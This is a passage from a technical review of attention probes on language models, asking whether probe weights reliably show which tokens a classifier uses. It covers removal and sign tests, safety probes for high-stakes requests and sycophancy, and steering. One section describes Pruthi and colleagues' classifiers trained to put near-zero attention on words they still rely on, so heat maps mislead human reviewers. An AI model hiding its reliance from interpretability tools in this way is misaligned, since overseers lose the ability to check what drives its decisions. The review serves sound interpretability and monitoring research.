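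Next, they removed items one at a time until the decision changed. A good ranking of importance should change the decision with few removals. They compared four rankings: random order, attention weight, the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight, and the gradient multiplied by the weight. Ranking by weight usually took fewer removals than random order but more than either ranking that used gradients. In every network that used context, the texts where the plain gradient took fewer removals than the weights outnumbered the texts where it took more by at least 1.6 to 1.

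These rankings correspond to the three maps of a linear probe with two classes. The gradient of the output with respect to a token's weight is the token's score, and multiplying it by the weight gives the token's contribution. Serrano and Smith's results therefore agree with Hense and colleagues' results on pathology slides, where scores and contributions also did better than weights. The two studies used very different data, so the weakness of the weights is unlikely to be specific to text.

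None of the four rankings is guaranteed to find the smallest set of items that changes the decision. Finding it by brute force would mean trying every subset, which Serrano and Smith rule out as too slow. For a linear attention probe with one head and two classes, however, it is easy. At a threshold of 50%, the decision depends on the sign of the output plus the constant b, which is the sum of the contributions when each score includes b:

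f + b = Σᵢ αᵢ(vᵢ + b)

Removing tokens deletes their terms from the sum. Rescaling the remaining weights multiplies the remaining sum by a positive number, which cannot change its sign. Ranking tokens by αᵢ(vᵢ + b), which includes the constant b, therefore gives the shortest list of removals that reverses a decision. For a positive decision, the tokens with the largest values are removed first, and for a negative decision, those with the most negative values.

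In the jammer request, where b is zero, removing "research" leaves an output of −0.30, and also removing "purposes" raises it to +1.90. No single removal would have reversed the decision. Ranking by weight happens to pick the same two words, but it would also pick any token with a large weight and a score near zero, and removing such a token does little to reverse the decision. With several heads, the shortcut is no longer exact, because each head rescales its weights by a different amount.

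Context also affected how many removals it took to change a decision. For recurrent networks that pooled hundreds of words directly, Serrano and Smith often had to remove a large fraction of the text. Networks that used only nearby words changed their decisions after far fewer removals, and those without context after fewer still. Without context, ranking by weight was about as good as ranking by gradient, or better. Serrano and Smith conclude that a recurrent network spreads the evidence from a few words over many hidden states.

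Language models also mix information between tokens, so many attention probes would probably make the same decisions without the tokens they give the most weight.

### Sign and size

A token with a high weight can also push the output away from the prediction the heat map is supposed to explain. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) tests for this using the item with the largest absolute value in an explanation. If that value is positive, removing the item should lower the classifier's confidence in its prediction. If confidence rises instead, the explanation has the wrong sign, which the paper calls a faithfulness violation.

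Liu and colleagues ran this test on nine datasets and a range of networks. They also combined the weights with the gradient of the prediction. The table shows, for three of the datasets, how often each explanation had the wrong sign.

| Explanation | Yelp (restaurant and other reviews) | AG News | VQA 2.0 (questions about images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Weight × absolute value of gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
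| Weight × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Weight × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

The weights do badly because they have no sign. In a Yelp review that mixes praise such as "good service" with complaints such as "horrible garbage", a weight map can only highlight both. Adding only the sign of the gradient reduced the errors considerably, and using the full gradient removed most of them.

Established tests of faithfulness did not detect wrong signs in explanations. Liu and colleagues found that sufficiency scores, for example, were about the same for explanations with many wrong signs as for those with few. They suggest this is because such tests remove many items at once, which can hide an error in the highest-ranked one.

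How much a token contributes also depends on the size of the vector its weight multiplies. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) studied the attention layers inside BERT, an older language model. Each attention head computes vectors from the tokens, multiplies them by the weights, and adds up the results. A very short vector adds little even if its weight is large, so they measured the length of each vector after multiplying it by its weight.

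Earlier work had found that BERT's separator token, which marks the end of a passage, receives very large weights, although changing them hardly affects BERT's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the separator's vectors are short where its weights are large, with a rank correlation of −0.69, so it adds little information. For ordinary words, the correlation was only −0.06. BERT also gave common words shorter vectors than rare ones, but not consistently lower weights.

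They also used the weighted lengths to find which German word corresponds to each English word in a translation model. At the best layer, the alignment error rate fell from 29.8% with weights alone to 25.0% with lengths included. Because the error rate was measured against human-made alignments, the improvement shows a closer match to human judgment but doesn't necessarily mean the method is more faithful to the model.

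In a linear attention probe, the token score vᵢ measures how far the activation extends along the value vector, so it already contains the sign and relevant size that the weight αᵢ lacks. The contribution αᵢvᵢ therefore includes both without using the gradient or the activation's length. Multiplying the weight by the length would exaggerate the importance of a long activation perpendicular to the value vector, which contributes nothing.

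Even an exact contribution can fail the sign test of Liu and colleagues. For example, two tokens might have weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and scores of 1 and 5. The first token contributes +0.9 to the output of 1.4, but removing it raises the output to 5.

### Removing an activation and removing a word

For a probe on a language model, "removing a token" can mean dropping its activation from the probe's sum, or deleting the token from the text and running the model again, which also changes the later activations. Liu and colleagues used both kinds of removal, also tried replacing the token with a neutral one, and averaged the results. The average is useful for comparing explanations in general, but it cannot separate a token's direct contribution to the probe's sum from its effect on later activations.

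McKenzie and colleagues wrote one example prompt in which someone has collected a food delivery through emergency exit doors and asks whether this was very wrong. Their attention probe classified the prompt as high-stakes. When they removed the word "emergency", the classification changed to low-stakes.

The prompt is a clear false alarm, and the test shows that the word "emergency" affected the output. It doesn't show that the probe put a large weight on that word or gave its activation a high score. Deleting the word could change the activations at "exit", "doors" and every later word, and the probe's output may have depended on those. McKenzie and colleagues wrote the prompt by hand while looking for ways to mislead the probe, so it can't be used to estimate how often single words have this effect.

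Running both kinds of removal on the same prompt would separate the two routes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original output is +1.2, removing only the activation at "emergency" lowers it to +0.7, and deleting the word lowers it to −0.4. The word's own activation accounts for 0.5 of the total fall of 1.6, and changes at later tokens account for the other 1.1. A map of contributions could therefore describe the probe's arithmetic exactly and still seriously understate the word's influence.

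Removing an activation takes almost no computation, since the probe's output without it can be calculated from the weights and scores. Deleting each word in turn requires a new run of the language model for each deletion, which takes a lot of computation for long texts but is feasible for a sample. The test on the "emergency" prompt is the only removal test of either kind reported in the studies of attention probes on text discussed so far. It is therefore an open question how closely an attention probe's weights or contributions match the effects of deleting words across a whole dataset.

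## Constructed cases in which the weights mislead

In ordinary text, nobody knows for certain which words a classifier needed. Researchers can instead construct a case with a known answer, for instance by making the label depend only on certain words, and then check whether those words receive high weights. The main experiments of this kind date from 2019 to 2021, several years before the current attention probes, and most used networks trained end to end.

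### Classifiers trained to hide the words they use

In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019), Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues trained text classifiers to put almost no weight on chosen words while still relying on them. For one task, they labelled Wikipedia biographies as male or female purely by the pronouns in them. For another, which was to tell surgeons from other physicians, they discarded 90% of the female surgeons and male physicians so that gender became a useful clue. They also added an unrelated Wikipedia sentence to each film review in a set and tried to hide the classifier's reliance on the entire original review.

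To do this, they added a penalty to the training loss:

R = −λ log(1 − M)

Here M is the total weight on the chosen words, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when M is 0 and grows without limit as M approaches 1.

The table compares ordinary training with training at λ = 1. The simplest network pools word vectors that carry no context. For BERT, Pruthi and colleagues blocked attention between the chosen words and the other words at every layer, but let the classification token attend to both groups. The BERT rows show this token's weight on the chosen words, in the head where that weight is largest.

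| Task and network | Accuracy without the words | Accuracy, ordinary | Weight on the words, ordinary | Accuracy, penalised | Weight on the words, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, no context | 66.8% | 100% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Gender, BiLSTM | 63.3% | 100% | 96.8% | 100% | under 0.000001% |
| Gender, BERT | 72.8% | 100% | 99.7% | 99.8% | under 0.0001% |
| Occupation, no context | 93.8% | 96.3% | 51.4% | 96.2% | 1.3% |
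| Occupation, BiLSTM | 93.3% | 96.4% | 50.3% | 96.7% | under 0.01% |
| Occupation, BERT | 95.0% | 97.2% | 99.7% | 97.4% | under 0.001% |
| Film reviews, no context | 48.9% | 70.7% | 48.4% | 48.4% | 8.7% |
| Film reviews, BiLSTM | 49.1% | 76.9% | 77.7% | 61.0% | 0.07% |
| Film reviews, BERT | 50.4% | 90.8% | 96.2% | 90.2% | under 0.001% |

The gender task gives the clearest result. No network got above 72.8% without the pronouns, so the penalised networks must still have used them. The occupation task is weaker evidence, because the chosen words improve accuracy by only 2 to 3 points. On film reviews, the two simpler networks lost most or all of the accuracy they had gained from the reviews. Pruthi and colleagues call this task the only exception, but a BiLSTM that predicted graduate admissions from reference letters also lost its whole advantage when λ was 1.

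They then showed heat maps from the occupation classifiers to three graduate students, who judged whether gender had influenced each prediction. The students said it had for 66% of the predictions with ordinary weights and for none with penalised weights. They still rated the penalised maps 2.67 out of 4 for trustworthiness, against 3.00 for the ordinary ones. The study is small, but its results are consistent with Jacovi and Goldberg's argument that human judgement cannot establish faithfulness.

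Pruthi and colleagues found two ways in which the networks stayed accurate. The BiLSTM passed information about the pronouns to neighbouring words. When they set the pronouns' weights to zero after training, it still classified over 99% of the biographies correctly. The network without context could not pass information between words, and its accuracy fell to about 50% in the same test. It had instead learned much longer vectors for the pronouns, so that even a tiny weight had a large effect. Pruthi and colleagues do not explain how BERT kept its accuracy.

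A probe cannot change the activations it reads, so it could not copy either method exactly. But the language model has already passed information about "she" to later positions, and a query vector penalised for giving weight to "she" could learn to read gender from those positions instead. A probe could also use a longer value vector, which makes the tokens' scores larger. If "she" has a weight of 0.008 and a score of +250, it contributes +2 to the output, which can outweigh the other tokens' contributions when their scores are close to zero.

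### Weights that carry the label

Bai, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*, describe a different failure, which they call a combinatorial shortcut, in which the pattern of weights encodes the label for the rest of the classifier. For example, a network might highlight the first word of every positive text and the last word of every negative one, whatever those words are.

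In one constructed case, classifiers trained on IMDB film reviews could weight only nine tokens. Five were the opening words of the review, and the other four were the letters A, B, C and D, which appeared in every text and so carried no information. Each classifier computed its query from the whole review. The classifiers put 68.0% of the weight on A when the review was positive, and 93.4% on B, C and D when it was negative. These figures are averages over ten runs, measured on the training texts.

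Bai and colleagues kept the word vectors fixed, and the network computed their weighted sum. The vector for A happened to be slightly closer to "good" than to "bad", while the vectors for the other three letters were slightly closer to "bad". The network could therefore signal its prediction by moving weight between letters. The setup probably encourages this shortcut, since the first five words of a review often contain no opinion.

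Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, found an extreme case in methods that explain a prediction by selecting a few input features. A selector network receives the whole input and picks the features, and a predictor network, trained together with the selector, classifies the input from those features alone. With L2X, an existing method of this type, the predictor recognised handwritten digits with 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel.

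One pixel gives very little information about which digit an image shows, but the selector had recognised the digit and used the pixel's position as a code for it. Jethani and colleagues checked this with a separate predictor trained on random subsets of pixels, which could not have learned the code. Given the same selected pixels, it was right only 11.4% of the time, close to the 10% expected from guessing. The researchers also prove that if the input determines the label, there are at least as many features as classes, and the training loss penalises larger selections, the best solution selects at most one feature.

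Retraining the predictor on the selected features would not expose the problem, because the retrained predictor could learn the code again. The same problem weakens Wiegreffe and Pinter's evidence from the simple network that did better with an LSTM's weights, since some of the improvement could have come from weights that encoded the label.

### A comma that gets nearly all the weight

An attention probe has less freedom than these systems because each token's query logit depends only on that token's activation. But the softmax makes each token's weight depend on all the other logits too, which is enough for the weights to encode the label.

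The sentences "As for the food, it was superb." and "As for the food, it was dreadful." differ only in the last word, so a left-to-right model has the same activation at the comma in both. Only the activations at the last word and the full stop can reflect the difference. Suppose that the probe has learned very low query logits for every token except the comma and the full stop, and that it scores the comma −1 and the full stop +1 in both sentences. Let c be +1 for a positive sentence and −1 for a negative one. If the query logit is 0 at the comma and 6c at the full stop, the class affects the probe's output only through the query vector.

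| Token | Score | Weight, "superb" | Contribution, "superb" | Weight, "dreadful" | Contribution, "dreadful" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma | −1 | 0.0025 | −0.0025 | 0.9975 | −0.9975 |
| Full stop | +1 | 0.9975 | +0.9975 | 0.0025 | +0.0025 |
| **Output** | | | **+0.995** | | **−0.995** |

The output is (e⁶ᶜ − 1)/(e⁶ᶜ + 1), so the probe classifies both sentences correctly and with the same confidence. In the negative sentence, 99.75% of the weight is on a comma that holds no information about the class. The logit at the full stop has dropped, which shifts weight to the comma even though nothing has changed at the comma itself.

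The contributions still add up correctly, and the comma does supply almost all of the −0.995. But the contributions are as misleading as the weights about where the probe found the information. The scores don't help either, because they are the same in both sentences.

Removing activations also makes the wrong token look most important. Dropping the comma from the negative sentence changes the output from −0.995 to +1, while dropping the full stop changes it only to −1. The derivative of the output with respect to a query logit has a magnitude of about 0.005 for both tokens, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

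Swapping activations between the two sentences correctly shows that the output depends on the full stop. Giving the full stop in the "dreadful" sentence the activation from the "superb" sentence changes the output from −0.995 to +0.995, while swapping the commas' activations has no effect. The test works because it changes the activation at one position without changing the number of tokens.

A softmax probe cannot hide the class this way, because it computes its weights from its scores. Its output can differ between the sentences only if some score differs. It might still put most of its weight on the comma in the negative sentence, but the score at the full stop would have to be lower in that sentence, and a score map would show that.

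### A weight on a position and a weight on a word

In the "superb" sentence, the weight is in the right place, because the activation at the full stop holds the information. A heat map that highlights the full stop rather than "superb" may still puzzle a reader. The map of the "dreadful" sentence also highlights a punctuation mark, but the activation there holds nothing relevant. The two maps don't show which punctuation mark was informative.

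The activation at the full stop can be informative because the model has mixed the earlier words into it. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) used gradients to estimate how much each input word contributes to the activation at each position in BERT. A word's contribution to the activation at its own position fell steadily with depth, although it usually remained the largest single contribution. Most of the rest came from nearby words. They could still identify the original word from most activations, but less reliably in later layers.

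They conclude that diagrams of attention between words actually show attention between mixtures of words. In a left-to-right model, unlike in BERT, the mixture at each position never includes later words.

Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, measured how much weight punctuation received in ordinary LSTM classifiers. On Yelp reviews, punctuation marks made up 11.0% of the tokens and got 28.6% of the weight. On Amazon reviews, the figures were 10.5% and 34.0%. Mohankumar and colleagues suggest that each hidden state summarises the whole context instead of representing its own word.

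They also found that the hidden states within a text were very similar. Their measure, conicity, is the average cosine between each hidden state and the mean of all of them, and is 1 when all the vectors point the same way. It ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across their datasets. On IMDB it was 0.69, compared with 0.08 for vectors in random directions. If all the vectors are nearly the same, any set of weights gives nearly the same average, which helps explain why shuffling the weights often changed predictions so little.

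Conicity would be a poor measure for a linear attention probe. Adding the same long vector to every activation brings conicity close to 1, but it shifts every query logit by the same amount, which leaves the weights unchanged, and shifts every score by the same amount, which the constant b can cancel. For example, the vectors (20, 1) and (20, −1) each have a cosine of 0.999 with their mean, yet a value vector of (0, 1) gives them scores of +1 and −1. The spread of the token scores is a better measure because the output lies between the lowest score and the highest.

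### Which problems contributions solve

Contributions correct errors of size and sign, but not errors about where the information came from.

| Problem | Do contributions show it? | A more direct check |
|---|---|---|
| A tiny weight multiplies a very large score | Yes | None needed |
| A highly weighted token counts against the prediction | Yes, through the sign | None needed |
| All tokens have nearly the same score | No, the contributions look like the weights | Compare the scores, or drop the token |
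| The probe reads a word's information at a later position | No, they credit the later position | Change the word and rerun the model |
| The weights carry the class | No, they credit the token that gets the weight | Swap activations between texts of different classes |

Suppose three tokens each have a score of 2, and their weights are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. Their contributions are 1.8, 0.1 and 0.1, which makes the first token look decisive, but the output is still 2 if that token is dropped and the remaining weights are rescaled to sum to 1.

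In the pronoun experiment, a contribution map would have shown that the network without context relied on the pronouns, because their long vectors would have produced large contributions. The map would have missed this reliance in the BiLSTM, where the contributions would have come from the neighbouring words.

### How often this happens in ordinary training

A single counterexample refutes the claim that the largest weight always marks the information, but it cannot show how often ordinary training produces misleading weights. Pruthi and colleagues explicitly rewarded their classifiers for hiding words, and Bai and colleagues gave theirs only five real words to choose from. Jethani and colleagues used an existing method with its normal training objective, so the failure occurred without any extra incentive, although a limit of one pixel is extreme. The punctuation figures come from ordinary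 training, but only of LSTMs.

*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) draws a similar distinction, accepting Wiegreffe and Pinter's trained adversary as a criticism of searching for alternative weights after training, but not as a measurement of faithfulness. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) holds that attention maps can suggest hypotheses about a model, but that testing those hypotheses requires interventions.

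Evidence from transformers is limited. Pruthi and colleagues tested hiding on only one, BERT, which does not read from left to right. Liu and colleagues included two ordinarily trained transformers for images and text, VisualBERT and LXMERT, in their sign tests. But contributions largely fix errors of sign, so these results help little in judging how often weights carry the label.

The comma problem may be uncommon in attention probes. It matches the inferior solution with reversed directions, which Duranthon and colleagues reached only by starting the optimisation there. EleutherAI's probe starts as a mean probe, so its value vector first learns whatever evidence the average activation contains. This should favour scores that depend on the class, but it doesn't rule out weights that also depend on the class.

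A researcher could look for the problem by comparing a probe's average stored weights and scores for common tokens, such as commas, between the two classes. The warning sign is that the weights differ while the scores hardly do. A difference in weight alone is not suspicious, because an alarming word in positive texts will draw weight away from the commas. None of the studies of attention probes described earlier reports this comparison.

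### Remedies and their costs

Bai and colleagues propose two ways to stop weights from carrying the label. In random pretraining, the researcher trains the rest of the network with random attention weights, then freezes it and trains only the attention. In the other method, the researcher gives each training example an importance of P(y)/P(y|m), where y is the label and m is the set of weights. Examples whose label is easy to guess from the weights then count for less.

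Both methods reduced the weight on the letters A to D. With random pretraining, it fell from 68.3% to 6.9% in positive reviews and from 93.5% to 20.6% in negative ones. With reweighted examples, it fell to 6.5% and 6.7%. To see whether the explanations improved, Bai and colleagues applied both methods to a version of L2X that also received the output of the model it was explaining. They measured how often the explained model produced the same output when given only the selected features.

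| Method | IMDB | Handwritten digits (3 or 8) |
|---|---|---|
| L2X with the model's output | 48.8% | 94.9% |
| With random pretraining | 97.1% | 66.3% |
| With reweighted examples | 94.3% | 99.8% |

Random pretraining did badly on the digits, probably because a few random pixels rarely identify a digit, so the network learns little from them. Reweighting needs an accurate estimate of P(y|m), which keeps changing during training, and it relies on assumptions that may not hold.

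Jethani and colleagues' remedy, REAL-X, trains the predictor on random subsets of the features while the selector learns. On handwritten digits, REAL-X's accuracy was 93.8%, compared with 96.0% for L2X and 97.8% for a model that saw every pixel. The separate predictor was 86.7% accurate on REAL-X's selections and 11.4% accurate on L2X's. In artificial data, one feature's only role was to determine which others mattered, like the full stop in the comma example. REAL-X always selected that feature, whereas L2X selected it in 24% to 62% of cases. But REAL-X also selected more irrelevant features than some of the other methods.

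To keep hidden states from being nearly identical, Mohankumar and colleagues either added conicity, a measure of the states' similarity, to the training loss or removed from each state its component along the mean of the earlier ones. Adding conicity to the loss cut punctuation's share of the weight on Yelp from 28.6% to 3.1%. Accuracy fell by about 1 point on IMDB and by 5 points on a question-answering task built from CNN articles. Both methods require retraining the network that produces the hidden states, so a researcher who probes a frozen model cannot use them.

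In *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) tried to counteract mixing by multiplying each weighted hidden state by a learned score for the word itself, regardless of context. Across five kinds of network, including BERT, F1 mostly stayed about the same, though one variant lowered BERT's from 0.91 to 0.85 on film-review sentences. In networks with dot-product attention, the simplest variant improved rankings by weight times gradient. Removing the top-ranked word changed 11.8% of decisions, up from 8.2% without the scores. But the method made rankings by weight alone less informative, and the same figure fell from 5.4% to 4.3%.

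Brunner and colleagues suggest subtracting the part of the weights that has no effect on the output, and call the remainder effective attention. For BERT, this removed a misleading peak on the separator token. For a linear probe with one head and one output, the weights affect the output only through Σᵢ αᵢvᵢ, so the subtraction leaves f·vᵢ/Σⱼ vⱼ² for token i. This is the token's score multiplied by a number that is the same for every token, so the result is a rescaled score map and cannot be used to detect the comma problem.

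A researcher could easily adapt random pretraining to an attention probe by training the value vector with random token weights, freezing it, and then training the query vector. In the comma example, random weights carry no information about the label, so the value vector could reduce the loss only by giving the full stop a different score in each class. Training would also not push the comma's score far from zero.

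The remedy would make training hardest in long texts with little evidence, where selecting tokens helps most. If each random draw puts all the weight on one of 1,000 tokens, a single informative token gets it only once in 1,000 draws on average. If each draw spreads the weight almost evenly, the value vector learns from the same diluted average as a mean probe.

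## Whether the model uses what the weighted probe reads

A probe's weights can correctly mark where the evidence is even if the language model never uses that evidence. Training a probe doesn't use anything the model computes after the probed layer. Randomizing the parameters of all later layers would make the model write gibberish, but the probe would have the same weights, scores and accuracy.

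### Unused directions and unused positions

The model's later layers may not use the direction that the probe reads. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a minimal example in which an activation stores the same yes-or-no fact twice, as the pair (y, y). A probe that reads the first number is always right, but if the model reads only the second number, the probe's direction has no effect on the model's behaviour.

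The model may also not use the position that the probe weights. An activation in the prompt can affect the reply only if later tokens draw on it through attention in a later layer. No layer follows the final one, so its activation at "jammer" serves only to predict the next word, which the user has already typed. A probe on the final layer could put all its weight on that activation and classify every request correctly, even though the activation cannot influence the reply.

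### Control tasks, and one for the query vector

An older worry was that a probe might learn a task by itself and reveal little about the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check that works as follows for grammatical tagging:

1. Train a probe to give each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags.
2. For each word in the vocabulary, draw one of the 45 tags at random. Every occurrence of the word gets that tag, whatever the sentence.
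3. Train the same kind of probe on the same activations to predict the random tags.
4. Subtract the accuracy on the random tags from the accuracy on the real ones. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

A probe can learn the random tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The table shows results for the first layer of ELMo, an older language model.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
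|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger MLP gains 0.1 points on the real task and more than 20 on the meaningless one. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but more selective (31.4), possibly because the first layer makes it easier to recognise individual words.

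*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still presents selectivity as a baseline for probes, but the measure has critics. The prompting-based probe in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reached 74.5% on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that activations hold no information about random labels, because activations identify the word and the word determines its tag. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly a probe can encode the labels, and reports that this requires no tuning for selectivity.

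Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech probes label one word at a time, so they have no query vector. A control for an attention probe needs one label per text, and should test how easily the query vector finds a rare, meaningless cue. One could pick a few hundred words at random, give each a random binary label, and keep only texts that contain exactly one of them. Each text then takes the label of its word. A mean probe should do badly on long texts, where averaging dilutes the cue. An attention probe may do well, because a query vector with thousands of entries may be able to single out a few hundred unrelated words.

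It is useful to compare the attention probe's gain over the mean on the real labels with its gain on the coin flips. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attention raises AUROC from 0.81 to 0.85 on the real labels and from 0.60 to 0.90 on the coin flips. Then the query vector can evidently pick out arbitrary words, so the real gain might come from a few words that happen to go with the label in this dataset. A stricter test would keep the value vector from the real task and train only the query vector on the coin flips. High accuracy on new texts would mean that the weights alone can carry an arbitrary label, as they did in the comma example.

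Probing experiments need a separate control for position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will recover the answer. Patching in earlier states succeeds more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. On average, the real probes beat this control by 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. For an attention probe with a position bias, a researcher could similarly shuffle labels among texts of the same length and format.

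A control task changes only the labels, so even a highly selective probe may read information the model does not use. Checking this requires intervening on the model.

### Erasing a property and running the model

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, erased a property from BERT's activations and measured how well BERT could still predict words:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property, such as part of speech, from the activations.
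2. Remove the directions that the classifier used from every activation.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains and remove its directions too. Repeat until a classifier does no more than one point better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the cleaned activations to BERT's word-prediction layer and compare its accuracy with the original.

Removing many directions damages any model, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random ones. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly. (The words were visible in the input, which makes the task easy.)

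| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the most common label | Directions removed | Words predicted, random directions removed | Words predicted, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
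| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |

The probe identifies the start of a phrase far better than chance, yet BERT predicts words just as well without that information. Coarse part of speech is the clearest case of information that BERT uses, since removing it lowers performance by 32 points, while removing random directions lowers it by only 4. The evidence for grammatical relations is much weaker, because removing them takes out 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, and removing random directions instead does nearly as much damage.

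Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between a probe's accuracy and the property's importance to BERT, though six properties are too few to estimate a correlation well. The results also depended on whether the words BERT had to predict were hidden. When they were, removing information about phrase starts and ends lowered its accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for removing random directions. BERT may therefore make some use of phrase boundaries when predicting hidden words.

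Researchers often remove only the probe's own direction as a shortcut, but Jiang shows that this leaves the information in place. In small models trained on three formal tasks, such as tracking whether a string contains an odd number of ones, a new probe fitted after the removal was within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs. In the (y, y) example, deleting the first number disables the old probe, but a new probe can still read the second.

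The shortcut can lead to the wrong conclusion about the model. On two of the three tasks, removing one direction reduced the model's accuracy above chance by at most 4.9%. Removing directions repeatedly, as Elazar and colleagues did, reduced it by 78% to 98% in nine of the ten combinations of model and task, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it by at most 4%. In one run, however, the model solved the task as well as before even after 23 removals had left no linear probe able to read the answer, perhaps because the model encoded the answer nonlinearly.

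For an attention probe, information can remain at other positions as well as in other directions. If a researcher removes the value vector's direction only from the tokens with the most weight, a probe with a refitted query vector may still read the same evidence from other tokens. The check therefore has to refit both the query and value vectors. To show that the model depends on the information, the researcher would have to erase it at every position the model could use.

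### Steering along the value vector

Steering adds information instead of removing it. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* first compares pooling rules as detectors on Llama-3.1-8B. On unfamiliar high-stakes conversations, logistic regression on the mean activation had an AUROC of 0.774, the attention probe 0.755, and the last-token probes about 0.69. On sycophancy, where the model agrees with a user's false claim, the last-token and attention probes did best and the mean probes worst. The sycophantic and honest replies follow a template and differ mainly in the final answer, so averaging over tokens dilutes the difference.

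The paper then steers along three directions: the difference between the average activations of the two classes, the logistic regression direction fitted to mean activations, and the attention probe's value vector. It adds each direction at every token of a transcript that does not show the behaviour and asks the model whether the behaviour is present. An effect of 1 means steering moved the answer as far as a real example of the behaviour would.

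On unfamiliar high-stakes conversations, the largest push had an effect of 1.34 with the difference in averages, 0.68 with the value vector and 0.32 with logistic regression. Logistic regression, the best detector, was the weakest at steering. For sycophancy, the value vector steered best. Its effect rose steadily from −1.28 to +0.77 as the push went from strongly negative to strongly positive, while logistic regression had almost no effect.

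These numbers describe the model's judgement of a transcript, and its own writing changed much less. Steering with the value vector while the model wrote replies left sycophancy roughly unchanged, according to a language model that scored 24 replies per setting. A direction can evidently affect how a model answers a question about a behaviour without making the model behave that way.

The paper adds the same vector at every position, so these results do not test the token weights, though the weights may still matter indirectly. The paper suggests that the value vector steered well because the probe had fitted it on tokens where the classes differ. In one sycophantic reply, for example, the probe put 38% of its weight on the final answer. But the paper did not try steering along any last-token direction, which might have worked equally well. One could test the explanation by computing the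 difference between class averages twice, once with equal token weights and once with the probe's weights, and steering with each. Any difference in the steering effect would then come from the weights.

### Why a good detector can be a poor lever

A probe can improve by using dimensions that carry no information about the concept on their own. Suppose the concept raises an activation's first number by 1 on average and doesn't affect the second. Both numbers have noise with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Reading the first number alone gives an AUROC of 0.76. Subtracting 0.9 times the second number cancels most of the noise and raises the AUROC to 0.95. But adding a unit-length vector in the direction (1, −0.9) to the activation raises the first number by only 0.74 and also lowers the second by 0.67, a change unrelated to the concept.

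Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether this happens in practice. They built a series of directions from

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

where Δμ is the difference between the class averages and Σ is the covariance of the activations within the classes. I is the identity matrix. With a small λ, the formula cancels correlated noise as in the example. As λ grows, w turns towards Δμ itself. Sadeghi and Becker scaled each push to cause the same average change in the model's next-word predictions on neutral text, so no direction could win just by disturbing the model more.

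Across three models and two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment, detection worked best when λ was about the average variance per dimension, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for Δμ. Steering worked best when λ was 10 to 316 times the average variance. For truthfulness, the best detector steered only 21% to 64% as strongly as Δμ. The best λ for detection differed from the best λ for steering in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

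How much using the detector's direction weakens steering depends on the concept. For sentiment, the best detector steered about as well as Δμ, and an intermediate direction steered 27% to 56% better. But this advantage shrank or disappeared when Sadeghi and Becker used matched texts for detection and steering.

All these directions come from last-token activations, so the study doesn't involve learned weights. But it gives a reason to doubt that a value vector trained for accuracy points along something the model uses. The same doubt applies to the query vector, which may pick out tokens by a feature that the model's own attention layers never use.

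### A test of the weights themselves

To test whether the weights show which positions matter to the model, a researcher would have to intervene at some positions and not others. Neither steering study used a probe's weights to choose positions. McKenzie and colleagues deleted the word "emergency" and measured the effect on the probe's output, not on the model's reply.

In the earlier jammer request, the attention probe gives "research" 36% of the weight and "jammer" 13%. The researcher would replace the activation at "jammer" with one from a harmless request, let the later layers run, and record how much the model's log-odds of refusing change, then do the same at "research". If the change were 2.0 for "jammer" and 0.3 for "research", the weights would be misleading about how much each token affects the model's refusal, even though they correctly describe the probe's arithmetic. Over many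 texts, the researcher would compare the average effect at the highest-weighted tokens with the average effect at the lowest-weighted ones.

The comparison needs several controls:

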